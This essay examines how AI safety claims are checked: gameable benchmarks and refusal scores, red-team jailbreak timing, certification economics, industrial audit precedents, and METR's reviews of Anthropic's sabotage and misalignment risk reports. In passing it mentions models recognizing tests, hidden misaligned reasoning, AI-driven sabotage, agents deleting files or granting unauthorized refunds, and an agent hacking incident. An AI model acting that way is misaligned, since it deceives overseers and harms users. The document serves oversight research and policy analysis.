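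The R-Judge data show why criteria should be fixed in advance. Wang and colleagues tested whether models that do well on R-Judge also avoid blackmail and leaks, adjusting for knowledge. Across the same 18 models, the correlation was +0.41 when they scored R-Judge by how many harmless records a model cleared, +0.19 when they weighted harmless and unsafe records equally, and −0.46 when they counted only how many unsafe records it caught. A company could truthfully report whichever number suited it. Wang and colleagues wrote down their rules before each stage, but they present all their results as exploratory because nobody independent had recorded the date, a stricter standard than most developers apply to themselves.

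A score that measures how many hours skilled outside attackers need to get past a model's safeguards is harder to inflate than a percentage on a fixed list of prompts. In December 2025 the British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* announced that the time AISI's experts needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. The safeguards had improved a lot, but the experts still got past those of every system they tested.

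Rates measured in real use come closest to what customers and regulators want to know. OpenAI moved toward this by replaying about 54,000 past coding tasks, but measuring rare harms takes far more data. To be 95% confident that something happens less than once in 100,000 tasks, a company needs about 300,000 tasks without a case, and someone has to be able to recognize a case.

Outsiders usually can't see how people use a model, but they can build better tests if the company shares some of what it knows. For *Announcing Transluce's Mental Health Evaluation* (2026), Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 77 versions of AI models and users in a mental health crisis. It made these more realistic using anonymized information from OpenAI and Anthropic about real conversations of this kind. Newer models handled obvious crises much better than older ones but sometimes still struggled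 with less clear cases, such as role-play about suicide. Transluce also studied how the versions that most testers use differ from the apps that most people use. A good score for one is only indirect evidence about the other, and proving which version someone tested is a separate technical problem.

### The price of a good score

A company that has done no safety work can get a good score on a test like TruthfulQA just by training a more capable model, which it wanted to do anyway. If the model has also learned to recognize tests, its scores may improve further without anyone at the company intending it.

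Refusal scores are a little harder to game. A company that doesn't take safety seriously can make its model refuse almost everything, but this will annoy customers, and anyone who also measures how often the model refuses harmless requests will notice. Desai and colleagues found that models with better refusal scores tended to refuse more harmless requests, so a company that publishes only its refusal score is leaving out half the result.

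Holding off skilled attackers is the hardest safety result to fake. If a company wants a break-in to take hours instead of minutes, it has to build safeguards that last for hours. Those safeguards would protect the public from the same attacks even if the company only wanted the score.

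## Certificates and labels: when a seal separates good companies from bad

Most people who buy or regulate AI systems will never work through detailed test results. They can rely instead on certification, in which an assessor checks a product or an organization against a stated standard and announces whether it passed. In *AI Certification*, Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues (2021) point out that a certificate can also cover facts that customers could never discover by using a product, such as how thoroughly its maker tested it. But a certificate reduces the assessor's findings to a pass or fail, and the company seeking it often chooses the assessor.

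### What pass or fail leaves out

Suppose companies' safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and a certifier passes every company above a cutoff. Buyers see only who passed, so their best guess of a company's score is the average for its group, either those that passed or those that failed.

| Cutoff | Average of certified companies | Average of the rest | Share of the variation in safety that the label reveals |
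|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | none left | 0% |
| 10 | 55 | 5 | 27% |
| 50 | 75 | 25 | 75% |
| 90 | 95 | 45 | 27% |

(The last column is the variance between the two groups divided by the total variance.) With a low cutoff, buyers can identify a few very bad companies but learn little about the others. Even with the best cutoff, companies scoring 51 and 100 get the same seal, so the seal gives the company scoring 51 no reason to improve. Replacing the seal with grades, with cutoffs at 25, 50 and 75, would reveal 94% of the variation.

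Even a seal that every company holds may have done some good, if the worst companies had to improve to get it.

### Why certifiers may prefer an easy test

Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole's *A Model of Forum Shopping* (2006) studies how the owner of a product chooses among certifiers. An easy certifier is more likely to approve the product, but its approval is less persuasive. In a simplified version, buyers want an expected score of at least 60 and know each certifier's cutoff, while the company doesn't yet know its own score. Without a certificate, buyers expect 50. Approval from a certifier with a cutoff of 20 raises this to 60, the minimum they want, so the company chooses that certifier and has an 80% chance of passing, which is higher than it would have with a stricter one.

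A company with a worse reputation, whose score buyers expect to be anywhere from 0 to 80, needs a cutoff of 40 and passes only half the time. The companies that go to strict certifiers may therefore be the ones that most need to persuade people, and a well-regarded company with a lenient certifier isn't necessarily hiding anything. This assumes that buyers can tell certifiers apart. If they treat every "AI safety" seal alike, all companies will go to the most lenient certifier.

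Alessandro Lizzeri's *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (1999) considers what a certifier with no competitors would choose to reveal. Suppose each point of safety is worth $1 to buyers and companies know their own scores. If the certifier publishes exact scores for a fee of P, a company with score t gets t − P by paying. The companies that don't pay average half of the lowest score that does. The company at the margin is therefore the one for which

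t − P = t/2, or t = 2P.

The most profitable fee is $25, which companies worth more than 50 pay, so the certifier earns an average of $12.50 per company in the market. The certifier could instead give a seal to anyone who pays and reveal nothing else. If buyers assume that a company without a seal is worth 0, every company will pay up to $50 to be considered average, and the certifier earns four times as much.

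Lizzeri also showed that competition can push certifiers to reveal everything they learn. In Lerner and Tirole's model, by contrast, companies that can choose among certifiers look for a lenient one. Competition probably helps when buyers understand what each seal means, but AI buyers mostly don't yet.

### A program without outside checks

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association later created Responsible Care, a set of codes on matters such as preventing pollution and accidents, and made it a condition of membership. In the program's early years, members assessed their own progress, with no outside checks or explicit penalties.

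Andrew King and Michael Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) compared members with other chemical companies, using federally required reports of toxic releases from roughly 3,600 plants owned by about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. Members tended to be dirtier than others in their line of business when they joined, and then improved more slowly.

The later study *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger, 2013) reached a similar conclusion with 1,759 plants and data up to 2001. It estimated that plants in the program produced 15.9% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants outside it. In companion work, however, the same researchers estimated that the program made accidents 69.3% less likely, or about three fewer a year for every hundred plants.

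These estimates depend on how well the researchers adjusted for which companies chose to join, but the contrast makes sense. An explosion destroys the company's own plant and may kill its workers, while the neighbors bear most of the harm from pollution. Members seem to have followed the codes where it was in their own interest. AI developers may do the same, since a developer loses business when its agent deletes a customer's files but may lose much less when the agent helps a criminal attack a stranger.

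In the 2000s the association began requiring members to have outside auditors certify their management systems. Both studies cover earlier years, so they are evidence against the program as it ran before that requirement and can't be used to tell whether the auditors helped.

### Real gains and ceremony under one standard

ISO 14001, the environmental management standard that some American firms declined to adopt, has had outside auditors from the start. It requires companies to set environmental goals, assign responsibility for them, monitor progress and correct problems, but it doesn't limit how much they may pollute.

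According to Cihon and colleagues, studies have linked holding the certificate to having environmental practices, and those practices to better performance. These two links don't guarantee that certified companies perform better on average. If each correlation were 0.5, the correlation between holding the certificate and performing well could be anywhere from −0.5 to 1.

A direct comparison is therefore more useful. *Covenants with Weak Swords* (Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash, 2005) compared more than 3,000 American plants and found that certified ones reduced their toxic emissions faster than others, after adjusting for which plants chose to join. The "weak swords" are audits without published findings or strong penalties.

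Olivier Boiral studied nine certified organizations in Canada for *Corporate Greening Through ISO 14001* (2007) and found that much of the activity was ceremonial. Procedures and records satisfied auditors but were only loosely connected to daily work. Nine organizations are too few to show how common this is, but an average improvement across thousands of plants could still include many that changed nothing. Cihon and colleagues add that a company may adopt some parts of a standard in substance and others only in form, and that some studies found more substantive adoption among companies with higher revenues.

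### Twenty invented products

The US government's Energy Star label marks appliances that use little energy. In 2009 and 2010 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, tested the program by setting up four fake manufacturers and applying for the label on 20 products that didn't exist. It got the label for 15. The program rejected two and had not responded about the other three when the test ended.

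One successful product was a gasoline-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator. Another was a "room air cleaner" whose photograph showed a space heater with a feather duster and strips of flypaper attached. Real companies contacted some of the fake manufacturers about buying their products.

The GAO's test shows that the program would not have caught a determined fraud. It doesn't show how many real products carried the label without qualifying for it. A real manufacturer also has rivals who can buy its refrigerator and measure how much electricity it uses. Still, the government tightened the program in response, and since 2011 manufacturers have had to get their products tested in a recognized laboratory and certified by an outside body.

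### Which features seem to matter

| Program | Who checked | What the standard covered | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, early years | Members themselves | Management practices | Fewer accidents, but no sign of less pollution |
| ISO 14001 | Outside auditors | A management system | Faster cuts in emissions on average; ceremony in some organizations |
| Energy Star, before 2011 | Mostly the manufacturers | Energy use | Labels for 15 of 20 invented products |

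Energy Star required products to achieve certain results, but it failed the GAO's test because hardly anyone checked whether they did. ISO 14001 has outside checks but no required level of performance, so a company with high emissions can pass. A certification program probably needs both outside checks and a required level of performance.

The assessor also has to gather evidence independently. Cihon and colleagues recommend qualified assessors who don't rely on the applicant's documents, and continuing assessment instead of a single visit. The GAO's invented products existed only as documents, so one request for a sample would have exposed them. A field experiment with pollution auditors in India showed that it also matters who selects and pays the assessor.

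The evidence on expulsion is weaker. Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared four trade associations' programs in 2003 and found signs that programs without a credible threat of expulsion attracted companies that polluted more. But four programs is a small sample, and they differed in other ways. The argument from incentives is stronger. A company with poor practices gains the most from sharing its industry's good name, so it will join any program that can't expel it.

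Cihon and colleagues also want failure to carry a heavy penalty and assessment to be easy enough that good companies apply. These aims can conflict, because a cautious company may not apply if it could lose its reputation over an honest mistake.

### What AI certificates cover

The best-known certificate for AI companies is based on ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. The standard closely resembles ISO 14001. To earn the certificate, a company must assess the risks and effects of its AI systems, assign responsibilities, monitor results and correct problems. An outside auditor checks that it does so. In January 2025, Anthropic announced that it had obtained the certificate.

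The certificate covers a management system and doesn't certify any model. The company decides which of its activities the audit covers, which of the standard's controls apply, and how much risk is acceptable. Two developers could therefore get the same alarming result on the same test, make opposite decisions about release, and both keep their certificates. A certificate usually lasts three years, with yearly checks, and a developer may replace its models many times in that period.

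The certificate gives some information, since a company with no one responsible for AI risk would have trouble getting it. Potoski and Prakash's results also suggest that similar systems do some good on average. But ISO 42001 certification does not mean that a model is safe.

Newer schemes test products. In 2025, a startup called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. It includes tests, repeated at least every three months, in which testers try to make the agent misbehave. The company also offers insurance for agents that meet the standard, so it has a financial reason to be strict, because it may have to pay when a certified agent causes damage. This incentive applies only to losses the policy covers, so it is better suited to a customer service agent that promises unauthorized refunds than to a model that helps someone start an epidemic.

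Because AI technology changes quickly, Cihon and colleagues advise certifiers to emphasize governance criteria of lasting value, such as ethics training for developers, and to revise technical criteria as needed. But when a management system is certified on such lasting criteria, a company can more easily qualify with paperwork. Qualifying on paper is much harder when a product must block a particular attack to be certified, though that requirement may be obsolete within months.

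*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels for the most advanced developers. At level 1, auditors examine a system for a limited time. At level 4, they would verify the company's claims continuously, using methods meant to work even if the company tried to deceive them. The paper suggests level 1 as the general starting point and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

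The levels describe how much confidence an audit deserves, not how safe a company is. An auditor working at level 4 could conclude that a company is dangerous. The levels are useful because a plain seal omits this information, but they are easy to misuse. If a company advertised "level 3 assurance" without the auditor's findings, the public would know how thorough the audit was but not what it concluded.

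### A standards body run by the developers

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led body that would vet the most capable models before release and slow the industry if necessary (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*). He based the idea on FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. FINRA writes rules, inspects its members, and can fine or expel them. Its members fund it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, oversees it.

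The proposal no longer includes a role for the government. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the three companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. They then planned their own body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and hoped to launch it by early 2027. Its standards would cover how companies test models before release, how they report safety incidents and how outside auditors earn certification. In late September, the companies were still considering candidates for chief executive, and they had not defined the body's enforcement powers or announced how it would be funded, although a body modeled on FINRA would normally be funded by its members' fees.

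Gold (2026) reported in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had advised President Trump against the idea.

Without a government role, the new authority would have less power over AI companies than FINRA has over brokerage firms. A brokerage firm that deals with the public generally has to belong to FINRA by law, so expulsion can end its business. An AI company that left the new authority, or never joined, could go on selling its models. The authority could damage the company's reputation, and perhaps its sales to cautious customers, but could do nothing more unless a law, an insurer or a large buyer required membership.

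On September 29 the White House and six companies agreed on a separate voluntary accord. Trump told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other", according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). In December the six (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) accepted deadlines, listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By December 31 each is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timeline for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

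The timing is a problem because the companies are to hire auditors by the end of the year, a month before they must have the internal standards in place and probably before the authority that would certify auditors is working. Each company can therefore choose its auditor without common criteria, and the public can't easily tell a strict auditor from a lenient one. Lerner and Tirole's argument gives the most reason to worry under these conditions.

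### Whether to start with a weak standard

A new body that depends on volunteers will probably begin with requirements its founders can already meet, and there are good reasons to accept this. Methods for testing AI safety are still immature, so a strict standard based on them could force companies to optimize for the wrong thing. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) takes a gradual approach, in which developers and outside experts work out voluntary practices that could later inform formal standards. A low bar can also single out the most reckless companies, as the cutoff of 10 does in the first table, while a high one might leave the body with too few members to matter.

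Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator that the White House controls. That argument supports independence from politicians, but a body that the largest developers set up and run would not be independent of the industry.

The main argument against starting with a low standard is that nobody may raise it later. Companies that hold the seal already benefit from it, and if they control the standard, raising it could cause them to lose their own seals. Meanwhile, the public may assume that the problem is being handled, and legislators may feel less pressure to act. Graham Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, accepts a narrow role for self-regulatory bodies but says they can't replace public oversight.

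Weak programs sometimes get stricter. Responsible Care added outside certification more than a decade after it began. Energy Star began in 1992 and tightened its rules within a year of the GAO's report, so the change came from an embarrassing test by investigators independent of both the program and the manufacturers. An AI standards body would need similar outside testing, which the plan as reported doesn't include.

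Stronger rules on what follows a failed assessment would also help. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, says that outside testing could become a "checkbox exercise". To prevent this, she wants measurement standards, a way to tell affected outsiders about failed checks, a clear division of responsibilities and a duty to fix what testers find.

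A weak first standard seems acceptable if the founders publish dates for stricter ones at the start and give people outside the member companies the power to enforce them. Otherwise, it is safer to assume that the first standard will last. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argued in July that early design choices would decide whether such a body works. The companies have since made one of the most important choices by going ahead without government oversight.

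### The price of a seal

A company that only signals safety could get a management-system certificate without making any model safer. It would have to pay an auditor, write the required procedures and have staff follow them well enough to pass. That takes money and time, but little compared with what a large developer spends on a model.

A seal that depends on testing costs more to get without the substance, but how much more depends on what happens to companies that fail. Suppose the seal is worth $50 million, each assessment costs $1 million, and a hollow company has a 20% chance of passing. If failures stay private, it can keep applying until it passes, which takes five attempts on average and costs $5 million. If every failure is public and costs it $20 million in lost business, one attempt is worth

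0.2 × 50 − 0.8 × 20 − 1 = −$7 million,

and it doesn't apply. A careful company with an 80% chance of passing would still expect to gain $35 million. But if the standard is so low that the hollow company passes 90% of the time, it expects to gain $42 million, and publishing the failures won't keep it away.

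## Outside evaluators: who chooses, pays, sees and publishes

Under the White House accord, each company picks its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to avoid upsetting the company. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from factories in western India, where four economists changed pollution auditors' incentives and then checked their readings.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

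The state of Gujarat requires factories that could pollute heavily to have a private firm measure their emissions every year. Under the old system, the factory chose the firm and paid it, and the firm's report went to the state's pollution regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative, which they describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Working with the regulator, they divided 473 factories at random into two groups. One group kept the old system. In the other, for two years,

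- the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random;
- the auditor got a fixed fee from a common pool, and nothing from the factory;
- technicians from other institutions revisited a random sample of factories and repeated the measurements;
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Technicians also took independent readings in the group that kept the old system. Auditors there had reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the independent readings showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' figures were just under the legal limit, which is hard to explain by careless measurement.

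Under the new terms, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. That figure covers several pollutants. If it also holds for particles alone, and every violation the auditors reported was real, a hundred factories would divide up like this:

| | Old system | New terms |
|---|---|---|
| Within the limit | 41 | 41 |
| Over the limit, but reported as within it | 52 | about 10 |
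| Over the limit and reported as over it | 7 | about 49 |
| Chance that a clean report is true | 44% | 80% |

Someone who knew nothing about a factory would have put its chance of complying at 41%. Under the old system, a clean audit raised that estimate to 44%, so the regulator learned almost nothing from the audits.

Some audit firms worked in both groups at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new terms. These firms evidently knew how to take accurate readings, so the old system failed mostly because of its incentives. The factories with reformed audits also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

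Duflo and her colleagues tested the changes as a bundle, so their results don't show which one mattered most. The fixed fee was also higher than factories had typically paid, and some auditors may have begun to measure properly because they could now afford to. A government that copied only the random assignment couldn't count on the same improvement. The factories presumably cleaned up because the regulator receiving the reports could punish them, and a country without such a regulator might get honest reports but the same amount of pollution.

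### The same questions for AI

The experiment suggests four questions about any outside evaluator: who chooses it, who pays it, what it can see and who decides what it publishes. An AI developer usually controls more of these than a Gujarati factory did. A pollution auditor could put a probe in the chimney, but someone evaluating an unreleased model sees only what the developer provides. The auditor's report also went to a regulator even if the factory objected.

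The most closely documented case is Anthropic's relationship with METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no compensation for its evaluations. AI companies do give it free access to their models.

That is a better answer on payment than most auditors can give, but access can influence an evaluator too. Let V be what continued access is worth to it, q how much a harsh report raises the chance of losing that access, and R what it gains in reputation from a harsh report that turns out to be right. The evaluator has a reason to soften its report if

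q × V > R.

If access is worth $10 million to an evaluator and a reputation for toughness is worth $1 million, raising the chance of losing access by 10 percentage points cancels the gain from being tough. In the Gujarat experiment, being tough barely raised an auditor's risk of losing work, because a factory had no say in who audited whom the following year. Donors who value toughness can make a reputation for it worth more, which is probably METR's best protection.

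METR acknowledged in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of risks at AI companies, that its relationships with those companies had shaped the process. It had contested relatively few redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. METR stood by its conclusions and called for clearer disclosure standards in future assessments. Dropping a claim one can't defend is good practice. The missing comparisons are a bigger loss, because customers and regulators often want to know which company is worse.

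### METR's first reviews of Anthropic

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) argued that Anthropic's models at the time posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic released the report with one review by its own staff and another by METR.

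For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR an unredacted draft, the unredacted internal review, samples of raw test data and interviews with important employees. METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, and asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the work it relied on.

Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on its redactions. METR compared the redacted and unredacted versions and found the redactions reasonable. It said the only ones relevant to its own assessment concerned the computing power behind Claude Opus 4 and the differences between that model and its successor, Opus 4.1. Readers couldn't see the redacted text, but they had METR's assurance that it didn't undermine the argument.

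An earlier version of the review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the final version listed 3 and 9. Anthropic fixed many of the issues between the two versions, so the review improved the report before publication. METR's main remaining disagreement was about reasoning that a model doesn't write down. METR thought Opus 4 could in theory be doing a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests would miss, but it considered this unlikely and agreed that the risk was low.

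In March 2026 METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, again from an unredacted copy. Its next review, in May, was much more critical. Anthropic had argued in its February risk report that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Its evidence included a survey in which employees described how they used the model.

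METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this. The survey had too few respondents and answer options, its wording could have influenced the answers, and METR's earlier research had shown that people answer such questions unreliably. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no" and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before automating all of it.

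METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had only the report to go on. It accepted it because Opus 4.6 had by then been public for some time, METR's own tests had found it incapable of such work, and nobody had reported it automating an important field. This reasoning was reasonable, but it was possible only after the release. When Anthropic published its reassurance, readers had weaker grounds for believing it than the report suggested.

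Anthropic then revised its text, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* treats the problem with the survey's presentation as resolved. METR published both reviews and recommended reading the original, which covers the report as METR received it. That was good practice, because a reader who sees only the corrected version can't tell what the company would have published without a reviewer.

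The May review is good evidence that METR will publish findings that embarrass a company it depends on. It is weaker evidence about what METR would do if it thought a model was dangerous, because METR still agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion.

### A review that Anthropic could have vetoed

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR's next review, came out on October 20 and covered one section of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk discussed in that section from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary written the day after the risk report came out.

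Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. The reviewers changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments. They describe the review as relatively lightweight because they worked only from the internal version of the risk report. They could judge whether Anthropic's argument was coherent, but they couldn't check the evidence it cited.

If a company commissions only one review and publishes an approval, its right to veto publication doesn't make the approval less informative, because no company would veto good news. Suppose a reviewer would approve a careful company's work 80% of the time and a hollow company's work 30% of the time. With or without a veto, the careful company is 80/30, or about 2.7, times as likely as the hollow one to publish an approval.

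The harm comes from reviews that nobody hears about. A company that can quietly commission four independent reviews and bury the bad ones will get at least one approval with probability

- 1 − 0.2⁴ = 99.8% if it is careful;
- 1 − 0.7⁴ = 76% if it is hollow.

An approval is then only 1.3 times as likely to come from the careful company. If companies had to announce each review before it started, the public would notice when a review went unpublished, and a hollow company would lose most of the benefit of its veto.

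The effect of editing rights is harder to assess. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) could use the model for ten business days, but it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR drafted a summary for the system card, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR (2026) worked under the same terms for Mythos 5.2. METR could have withheld its approval, so presumably neither summary contains anything it considers false. But readers can't tell what METR would have written if Anthropic couldn't edit the text.

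### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that each leading company give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators station inside banks, and he committed Anthropic to the plan whether or not other companies followed. Sam Altman said he also supported the idea.

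Anthropic announced on October 15, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started giving METR such access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the six METR employees had company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic kept the authority to require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

By then, METR had spent two months studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It published the results on November 5 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work ran from August 12 to October 29 and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal figures on benchmark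 scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI.

This was far more than METR had seen before, but Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked nor was given the chance to try the unreleased models itself. METR relied on Anthropic's records of how well the models did.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate depends a good deal on the method.

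| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's index of benchmark scores | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, analyzed in other ways | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The index with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |

METR offers two possible explanations for the low figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make the recent gains look larger than they were. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. METR's staff disagreed about some of this. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the doubling may not extend to messier work.

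### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR also compared what Anthropic had told the public in August with what it had written privately. In the public risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI was speeding up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version had a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low. Anthropic then added privately that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

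The public sentence accurately reported Anthropic's best guess, but a reader would hardly have inferred from it that the estimate was just short of 2, or that the company thought the true figure might already have passed 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative and judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic crosses a threshold in its safety framework when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI's contribution is a plausible reason for the speedup. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had already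 crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Ajeya Cotra thinks the threshold has been crossed. She works at METR but was writing for herself, and she had not seen the unredacted assessment. Anthropic said in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The company and its critics could both be sincere, because an estimate of 1.9 with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 doesn't settle whether the true figure is above or below 2.

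METR found this difference in wording because it could read both versions of the report and was free to say that they differed. An outside test of the finished model could not have revealed it. This case is the best argument so far for giving outside evaluators internal access.

### What the redactions left

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the November assessment. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said it removed confidential details because they could help its competitors move faster.

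METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had used this power and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much is missing, which they wouldn't if Anthropic had edited the text without disclosure. They still have to trust METR for most of the reasoning.

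A dispute about causes shows what they lose. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and it was confident that growth in the computing power used for training didn't explain it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, replies that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more computing power for their experiments. He uses a model in which

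progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45.

Progress doubles if both inputs double, but rises only by a factor of 2^0.55, or 1.46, if labor alone doubles, which is less than half of the gain from doubling both. Tadepalli concludes that AI's own share of the acceleration is below 50%.

His argument matters in practice because it supports rules that limit computing power for research. Figures on how Anthropic's research computing has grown would help show whether he is right, but compute is one of the subjects the company says it can't fully discuss in public. Publishing them does carry a risk, since details of how to speed up AI research could help every competitor do it. But without them, the public has a number from METR, a plausible objection from an outsider, and not enough evidence to choose between them.

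### Arrangements at OpenAI and Google

METR also evaluates OpenAI's models. Its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a risk assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before its release, and its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions one of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR disclosed in its August 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the text, because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. In November 2025, OpenAI said that it offers outside testers compensation, that payment never depends on the results, and that it reviews what they publish for confidentiality and accuracy.

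Paying auditors the same amount whatever they find is better than tying their pay to the result, but it only partly solves the problem seen in Gujarat. Auditors there had a reason to write clean reports even without a bonus for each one, because they knew the factory could hire someone else the next year.

OpenAI has also let METR investigate a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. METR published its study in August 2026. Cotra (2026) says in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that METR included an appendix on its methods but withheld its prompts and code. She thinks a careful reader can interpret the findings about as well as she can, which is not true of the redacted assessment of Anthropic.

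Google named some of its outside testers when it released Gemini 3 in November 2025. It said it had given the UK AI Security Institute early access and obtained independent assessments from Apollo and two security firms, Vaultis and Dreadnode. Each could contradict a false claim about its work, but the list doesn't show how long the testers had, what they could see or whether Google could stop them from publishing. METR also reports that it has had access to internal models at Google, as well as at Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI.

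### What Europe's code requires

Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice must have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate the models that could pose the largest risks. A company can skip this only if the model is similarly safe to one it has already assessed, or if it can't find anyone qualified after an early search, such as a public call lasting 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

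The company also has to explain its choice of evaluators to the EU's AI Office and pass on any available reports from them. If it used none, it must justify that decision.

These rules let a regulator ask difficult questions, which is an improvement on voluntary arrangements in the United States. But the company still selects the evaluator and will normally pay for the evaluation. The old system in Gujarat was much the same. Companies were legally required to hire an auditor, whose reports went to a regulator, and the auditors missed most of the violations. The AI Office could have a second team repeat a random sample of the evaluations, as the Gujarat experiment did, without changing who chooses or pays the evaluator.

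The exception for companies that can't find an evaluator is sensible while few people have the skills, but a company can also qualify for it by looking late or offering poor terms. Publishing each call for evaluators, along with its terms, would make these tactics easier to spot.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator without full access to a company's systems learns much of what it knows from the company's employees. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

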